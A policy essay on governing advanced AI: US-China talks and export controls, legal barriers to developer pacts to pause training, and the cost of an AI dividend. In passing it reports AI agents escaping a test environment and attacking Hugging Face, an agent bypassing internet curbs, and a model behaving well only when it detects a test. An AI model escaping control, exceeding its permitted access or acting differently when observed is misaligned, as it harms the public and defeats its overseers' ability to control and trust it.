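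A state that catches another cheating can restart its own programme, cut off trade or, in an extreme case, threaten to bomb the data centre. Private companies have no comparable responses. A chip supplier could refuse to serve the cheating country, but its own government might order it to keep selling.

No court can fine a great power, so a treaty does not bind the unwilling the way a domestic law does. States keep such treaties mainly because they expect others to retaliate if they don't, just as the two developers kept their pact only while they expected to meet again. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that this may fail for a very powerful technology, because a single violation could give the violator too large an advantage for anyone to retaliate. State authority, though necessary for this institution, may therefore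 not be enough.

### A contract between an American and a Chinese developer

Suppose the leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart sign a contract to slow down by not training any model above a certain size for two years. To make the contract as strong as they can, they let an auditor from a neutral country enter their data centres, agree that arbitrators in Singapore will settle disputes, and each deposit $10 billion, which a company loses if it cheats.

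Both companies are sincere. But six months later, the American government begins to suspect that the Chinese military is training its own large model. The government now has three ways to end the slowdown.

The US government could order the American company to break the contract. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other work, and it protects companies that comply from claims for damages. Lawyers could argue about whether the Act covers an order to train a model, but Congress could pass a law that clearly does.

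The government could fund a rival American developer to train the larger model, because the contract binds only the two companies that signed it.

A government could also seize the work, including the data centres and the model's weights. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but doesn't require the owner's consent.

The Chinese government could do the same if it suspected the Americans. Its courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so they are even less likely to obstruct it.

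The Chinese company could take its American partner to arbitration. But courts and arbitrators generally excuse a company from a promise that its government has forbidden it to keep. If the arbitrators awarded the deposit anyway, the American government could reimburse the American company, since $10 billion is small compared with the US defence budget. The Chinese company could not bring a contract claim against the American government, which never signed the contract. It could not go to the International Court of Justice either, because that court hears cases only between states.

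Courts sometimes stop their own governments. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, mainly because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A court that blocked a seizure of AI models on the same grounds would be protecting the powers of Congress, which could then authorise the seizure itself.

The risk of interference weakens the contract even if neither government ever interferes. The American company may trust its Chinese partner completely and still doubt that Beijing will let the partner keep its word. The contract could still be useful while both governments are indifferent, and a government that wanted to break it would have to act, perhaps in public. But governments are not indifferent. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump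 said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country.

### Who enforces the rules, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules and when. The rules can apply while people develop the technology, when it might proliferate (spread to new holders), or when people deploy it.

| Stage | Companies and professions enforce | National governments enforce | An international body enforces |
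|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research limits that a profession sets for itself | Caps on the technology, backed by domestic law | An agency that monitors development and can stop it |
| Proliferation | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation agreements and export controls | A monopoly, with one body holding the technology |
| Deployment | Voluntary good practice | National standards, such as the EU's AI Act | International rules that pass into domestic law |

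Governance by companies and professions, called subnational governance, has had successes. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They relied on professional approval to enforce the rules. Professional approval has less influence on people whose rewards come from elsewhere, and it did not prevent a scientist from later creating gene-edited babies. A later conference on AI at Asilomar copied the format and produced principles, but no concrete measures to contain risk.

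Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that such pressure is too weak when a technology could shift the balance of power between states or make its inventor very rich. They also doubt that scientists' loyalty to their profession would survive a serious international crisis. Many of the workers who marched for peace in Vienna on May Day 1914 marched for war that August.

National standards have the force of law and work well for problems with how AI is deployed. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, the French still benefit. But a country that limits its own development of military AI may fall behind. Governments also tend to exempt themselves, for example by banning research on biological weapons except their own work on countermeasures.

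Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the four remaining options for controlling states' military work on AI potentially viable. A few powers could keep the technology to themselves and agree on how to use it, which the researchers call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could accept verified limits on development, or they could hand the most advanced work to an international monopoly. Finally, one actor could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, with or without the others' agreement.

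They argue that non-proliferation is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. Powerful states like it because it preserves their lead, and they have less reason to cheat because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. Inspectors can concentrate on goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. A few suppliers can sometimes impose non-proliferation without asking the countries they exclude.

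These are good reasons to think that non-proliferation is feasible, but weaker reasons to think that it would make AI safe. The precedents show that great powers have mostly accepted rules that restrain other countries. If the main danger is a race between the United States and China, a regime that leaves both free to continue does not remove it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise this and think it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is the most feasible.

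### What the nuclear treaty and its inspectorate do

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear energy.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. It checks whether countries can account for their nuclear material and whether anyone has diverted it from peaceful uses. It cannot punish a country for a violation, but it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

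The response to a breach therefore depends on powerful states. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the treaty worked because those states made it a central part of their foreign policy, protecting countries that complied and threatening those that did not. Some scholars think the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe after the Second World War.

An AI version would need a similar bargain. The leading countries would restrict access to the most advanced models and chips, agree on norms for using them, and compensate other countries. The compensation might be access to the models over the internet, without the weights.

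### Where the comparison breaks

The IAEA's most intrusive inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons. In an AI race, the United States and China most need inspecting, and great powers have never accepted inspections that intrusive.

Inspecting AI systems would also expose more than counting warheads does. Warheads are just as dangerous after inspectors count them, but a cyber weapon is much less useful once the other side knows how it works. A government that uses AI to find weaknesses in foreign computer systems would therefore have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from that AI.

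The materials are different too. Few people handle uranium, whereas people can copy model weights and run many AI systems on ordinary devices. Advanced chips are the best equivalent of uranium, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But if a modern economy runs on the same chips that train dangerous models, countries will resist restrictions on chips much more than restrictions on uranium.

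Nuclear weapons also became less worth racing for. Once both superpowers could strike back after any attack, an extra warhead added little to their security, which made it easier for them to agree to reductions. The advantage from more capable AI may not level off in this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation could be enough if developers learn to make a safe class of systems and have little to gain from going beyond it. But if each more capable system keeps offering a large advantage at some extra risk, the members of the club will keep racing, and one of them may eventually cause a disaster.

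AI is in one respect easier to control than nuclear weapons, because private companies do most of the advanced work and are more vulnerable to the law than states are. The European Union can fine Google billions of dollars, for example, but nobody could have fined the Soviet nuclear programme.

### Verified limits on great powers

Limits on development would address the race more directly, but they would require the leading powers to accept checks on themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but they considered nuclear weapons a better deterrent. The convention included no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The United States withdrew from its 1972 treaty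 with the Soviet Union on missile defence once the technology began to look practical.

The list also includes less discouraging cases. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Both could still hit the same targets with other missiles, so the case fits the claim about substitutes, but it shows that great powers will sometimes admit inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it capped the leading naval powers' battleships when most admirals still thought battleships decided wars at sea. But it limited ships rather than research, and battleships are very hard to hide.

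Whether verification works is partly a matter of timing. Let *D* be the time it takes to discover a violation and *R* the time that the other side needs to respond. Let *B* be the breakout time, from the start of the violation until the cheat has an advantage that nobody can undo. Verification protects the other side only if

*D* + *R* < *B*

Suppose a breakout takes nine months and an effective response takes four. Inspectors then have just under five months to discover the violation. If better methods reduce the breakout time to five months, inspectors have less than one month. A treaty can speed up discovery with a simple rule, such as a ban on all training runs above a certain amount of computing power. A rule that allows some large runs and forbids others would be slower to police, because inspectors would have to work out the purpose of each run.

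A simple limit soon becomes outdated, however. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. Many more organisations could then afford to train it, and it would be easier to train in secret. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, which would eventually cover a lot of ordinary business.

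Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, but they don't rule it out, because the rivals may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the best time to agree on limits may be before any state has a clear lead. A state that might lose the race has something to gain from limits, but one that expects to win will be reluctant to give up its advantage.

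### Export controls

A country can restrict a rival's AI without an agreement by blocking sales of what the rival needs to build it. Export controls rely on the state's power to license sales and to punish companies that sell without a licence. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict sales to China of certain AI chips or the machines that make them. The controls are effective because the supply chain has bottlenecks. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the United States has leverage over foreign chipmakers that depend on American design software.

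On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could still buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while trying to build its own supply, and was probably many years behind.

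A state can impose export controls without its rival's consent, but they don't limit its own AI development. The United States can use them to slow China while American companies continue as fast as before. That may help if a larger lead gives those companies time to be careful. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with less computing power may take more risks when it feels threatened, because it has no performance to spare for safety.

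The controls also encourage China to replace what it cannot buy. Trump acknowledged this at his November press conference, where he said he wanted to sell China only older chips but that China would make its own if it couldn't get American ones. If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to slow it down by withholding chips or offer them in a negotiation.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

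Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Washington on 24 September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. They planned to hold the next exchange by November and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

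The Chinese government confirmed both points but used a different name, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

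Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the incident channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. These were expectations for a meeting the following week, and he announced no limit on what either country could build.

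The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. According to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

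The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Bessent's own words also leave its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Without a text, nobody can say which version the presidents agreed to, or whether a person who approves a computer's recommendation in ten seconds counts as involved.

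The two governments were able to put other things in writing. In Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The declaration committed them only to dialogue, but each can at least cite it to the others.

Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

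By late November the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had published no limits on AI development and no way of verifying any. A quick warning might still stop a government from treating an accident as an act of war, for example if an AI system escaped its developers' control in one country and attacked the other's power grid. Shared testing methods would also make later verification easier, since two countries cannot check a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure them.

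As of early December, the leaders' next scheduled opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI is one of the summit's three main themes, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) describes an agenda built around deregulation, energy and technological innovation, so the summit is an unlikely place to agree on limits.

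### What private actors can contribute

Private individuals can do much of the preparation for this institution, though they can't run it. Scientists and former officials can hold unofficial talks to explore ideas their governments aren't ready to endorse, as scientists from both sides of the Cold War did at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 onwards. Participants can say what might be acceptable at home without committing their governments, which can disown a proposal that goes badly.

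Companies and universities can also develop verification technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a register that would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, and location trackers on the chips. Cryptographic methods might let a country prove that it had obeyed a limit without revealing what it was training. Another idea, based on the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon, is that a large training run would start only if both governments supplied a digital key.

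An adversary has to be able to trust such technology. China would not trust an American tracking chip that it couldn't take apart and study, but the more each side knows about the device, the easier it may be to tamper with. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. Private researchers are well suited to work on it because they can invite experts from both countries to attack a design. Making every chip company use the finished device would still require a law.

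Testing methods could spread with less help from governments. If American and Chinese developers used the same test for whether a model can plan a cyberattack, their governments could discuss the results without first arguing about the test. But some tests would have to stay secret, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could itself help someone make them.

Draft treaties take little effort to write and can save time later. A good draft would specify how to measure computing power, how inspectors would get access and what would count as a serious breach. Private proposals have influenced governments before. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share nuclear secrets with the Soviet Union in exchange for an open world without an arms race. His and others' suggestions led to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan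 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan failed because the great powers did not accept it.

Governments may also want private help with monitoring. If companies continue to do most of the advanced work, a government might let an independent body inspect them, because a rival state would trust that body's reports more than the government's own.

### When the governments are the racers

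The obvious objection to having states manage the race is that they are also competing in it. When Trump returned from Shenzhen, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." He had also said at the summit that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of the technology. A government that thinks this way may use its authority to speed up its companies, as the American government did in the thought experiment.

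The danger this objection describes is real, but it doesn't make private agreements a stronger alternative. A government can override a private contract if it wants to race, and it can sign a treaty that covers its whole country if it doesn't. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were racing, because each thought it would be safer with limits on both sides than with none.

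Some people would argue that winning the race is safer than stopping it, because a country with a large lead has time to be careful and its rivals eventually give up. On this view, limits could make things worse by keeping several countries close to a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this argument seriously, and a growing lead probably would reduce the pressure to cut corners. But the argument holds only if the leader gets far enough ahead before an accident happens and then treats everyone else well. If two countries both expect to win, both will race, even though at least one of them is mistaken.

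A harder version of the objection is that involving states could start the race it was meant to prevent. Companies still lead AI development, and states are easier to deal with while they treat it as a commercial matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that negotiations over an AI regime could make governments notice how far behind the companies they are and try to catch up. This would have been a strong reason for caution when few leaders cared about AI. It is a much weaker one now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI at their summits, and it would be hard to persuade either government to leave AI to its companies.

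## Agreements among companies to slow development

Frontier developers can agree to slow development without a government's help, but they may need government permission to carry out the agreement, because agreements among rivals to build less are highly suspect under American and European competition law, whatever their motives. Such an agreement also does not bind a developer that refuses to sign.

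### Pausing alone, pausing if others do, and pausing together

A company can pause development alone without anyone's consent, and it breaks no competition law because it has made no agreement with a rival. Its rivals, however, carry on. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a 2026 essay in which Anthropic admitted that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation that society lacks.

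In the same essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This conditional promise requires no action until the others slow down, so two companies that both make it can wait for each other indefinitely. Someone has to check what the rivals are doing and tell everyone when to stop.

OpenAI's charter contains another conditional promise, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter doesn't define "safety-conscious" or "close". Once OpenAI settled terms with the other project, the promise might become an agreement that restricts competition.

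Members of a joint pact must also decide what triggers a pause, what ends it, who settles disputes and what happens to members who break the pact. Felstead describes a pact that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

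A pause scheme carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if the companies sign a formal agreement. As a compromise, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the companies.

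### Why competition law stands in the way

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court would first look for an agreement. If five developers each decided independently to pause after the same accident, they would not have made one, even if they all stopped on the same day.

The court would then classify the agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* doubts that any safety argument would save a pact that a court classified as illegal *per se*.

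If the court applied the rule of reason instead, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would still be an obstacle for the developers. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public. Developers who said that competition in AI was too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

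Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on third parties. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. Features that make a pact credible, such as written commitments, notices to rivals and penalties for cheating, would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

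The legal risk of a pact therefore depends heavily on its wording. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second carries much less legal risk, but it may not slow development.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An agreement to slow AI development would have a better purpose, but it would also limit technical development.

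Article 101 also makes an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The Commission used this exception in 1999 to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. So a benefit like safety may be more likely to count under European law than under American law. A pact that stopped every frontier developer from improving its models might still not qualify, because it could leave too little competition.

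### Sharing safety information

Developers may worry about antitrust law even when they only want to share safety research, not agree to slow down. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that companies could save time and computing power by sharing their work on problems such as controlling models and blocking misuse. He warns that sharing this work directly risks breaking antitrust law, and concludes that a third party, either the government or a private governance body, has to pass the information on.

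An intermediary can remove commercially sensitive details. If a developer discovers that its model behaves well only when it detects a test, rivals need to know how the developer found out, but not the model's release date or the size of the next training run.

Ball probably goes too far in saying an intermediary is required. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, though Felstead notes they used only models already on the market, possibly because they feared antitrust scrutiny. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies also said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Using an intermediary wouldn't settle that question either, because rivals who agree on limits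 through one have still made an agreement.

### Ways to get permission

A business review letter is the easiest permission to obtain. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, can issue similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would reassure companies that want to share test results. It would be less reassuring to companies that want to agree to slow development, because a state attorney general or a customer could still sue.

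General guidance would help more companies at once. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when a safety pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

Congress has also passed antitrust exemptions, but none fits an agreement to slow development well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the exchange of information about cyber threats but does not address joint limits on development. Felstead suggests amending the research law to allow restrictions that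 demonstrably reduce risk, provided they are temporary and subject to review.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the president initiate a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives those who follow its terms a defence against antitrust claims. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair, then find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably do. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement and hold the meetings in public, and the attorney general reports on it to Congress every year.

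President Trump has used section 708 twice in his second term, for agreements to expand munitions production and the supply of nuclear energy. An agreement to slow AI development would instead need an administration willing to find that slower development was necessary for national defence. There is some argument for that finding, since AI systems that attack computer networks threaten defence, but it would be difficult for a president who thinks the country must win the AI race.

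A law requiring every developer to stop at a certain threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Developers can also lobby Congress together for such a law, even though they might not be allowed to agree on the same limit among themselves. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers.

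### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes commercial sense, but it lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

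In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first.

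The government has already slowed two companies' releases without any agreement among companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities.

Companies have also paused training on their own. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet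 access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are evidence that companies can show some restraint despite competition. But each company stopped because of problems with its own systems and decided for itself when to resume. A pause of a few weeks to repair a fault also sets a company back much less than a year of deliberate slowness. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked every developer to pause for six months. Most had no accident to fix, and Felstead notes that none paused.

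### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want to halt training.

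Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to each company, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step's coordination would need government support, and Holland & Knight quote a footnote that mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

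The first step would make the second more credible, because evaluators inside a company could see how it was using AI to design the next model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre where AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering questions about recipes.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its own model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).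 A pact without Meta would leave out a company with the money to gain ground while the others slowed down.

The US government mostly rejected the idea. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt by incumbents to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer who had concerns.

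The table sorts the three steps by the authority they need.

| Step | What companies can do themselves | State authority needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Admit evaluators by contract | None to begin; compulsion for companies that refuse | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| Coordination in democratic countries | Discuss safety standards; lobby together for a law | Permission for joint limits; compulsion for outsiders | Companies have sought an exemption; antitrust officials are sceptical |
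| Global coordination | Hold unofficial talks | Power to bind countries by treaty | The US and China are talking but have published no limits |

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about such an exemption in November. Most opposed one, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

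The first step has made the most progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord encourages other companies to take similar steps. For the second step, he outlined legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of frontier development, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered stopping AI altogether infeasible and undesirable.

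### Protecting incumbents or failing to restrain them

The first objection to a pact is that the companies joining it would profit from it. A developer that agrees to slow down spends less on training and can sell its current model for longer without fear that a rival will overtake it. The leading companies would want these benefits even if AI were harmless. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the accompanying rules would also burden newcomers more than rich, established companies. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

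Amodei answered, in a post on X reproduced by The Code, that Anthropic's preferred rules would slow only the best models and leave challengers free to catch up, which would hurt the leaders' business interests. His answer holds if the rules work that way, but it doesn't cover a pact that limits how fast every company may improve, since that would preserve the leaders' advantage.

Others fear that no pact would hold. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, writes that without government oversight, at least one company would be extremely likely to rush ahead and build misaligned superintelligence. The pauses of 2026 don't refute his view, because his prediction requires only one reckless developer.

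A pact to slow development can protect incumbents and still collapse, just as price-fixing cartels enrich their members and still often collapse. If a government approves a pact and punishes companies that break it, the pact becomes better at both preventing accidents and protecting incumbents. This is a strong argument against a blanket exemption from antitrust law. A narrow exemption could require published terms and an expiry date, forbid any discussion of prices, and let someone other than the developers decide when a pause begins and ends.

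If an agreement to slow down binds only the leading companies, challengers can catch up. Suppose the leaders are twelve months ahead of a challenger and agree to work at half speed. The challenger gains six months on them every year and draws level after two years. If the lead is only four months, it draws level after eight months. The leaders will then want to speed up again unless the challenger accepts the same limit, and if it refuses, only a government can impose it.

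## Distributing the gains from AI within a country

If AI makes a few companies extremely rich while many people lose their jobs, a country may want to share the money more widely. Someone then has to collect a share of the gains, decide who receives it, and pay it out. These three tasks need different powers, though proposals often treat them as a single job for the government.

### Collecting, deciding and paying

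Collecting money to distribute requires the power to tax only when the people who have it are unwilling to give it. A scheme that relies on gifts doesn't need that power, but it collects the most from the most generous companies and nothing from the least generous, which can free-ride on the others' contributions.

Deciding who receives the money is mainly a question of legitimacy. Few people would object if a rich founder spent her own fortune on malaria nets instead of helping unemployed programmers. If the money comes from a compulsory levy, the public has a much better claim to decide who receives it.

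Private organizations can pay the money out without state authority. The charity GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to poor households in several African countries by mobile phone. Governments have a practical advantage because they already keep records of nearly all residents. A private payer has to build its own list and keep people from signing up twice.

### What $1,000 a year would cost

The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost about $265 billion. That is more than half of what the federal corporate income tax raised in the 2025 budget year.

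It is also about twice the $135 billion in combined annualised revenue that news outlets reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* gave Anthropic's figure for the end of July, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* gave OpenAI's for late September.

Both figures are unaudited and came from unnamed sources. Anthropic's looks about right, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, relays third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's is less certain. In August, The Business Times put its annualised revenue at just over $40 billion, and at that level the dividend would cost two and a half times the companies' combined revenue.

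Annualised revenue is also a projection, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

The companies also have to pay for their computers and staff out of this revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs, was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. If the government had taken all of it, each American adult would have received about $6.

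So a levy on these two developers could not pay for the dividend today. The government would have to tax many more companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and businesses that use AI to cut costs, or wait for profits to grow. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year in profit, a 26.5% tax on that profit would pay for the dividend.

### Taxes on profit, capital and computing

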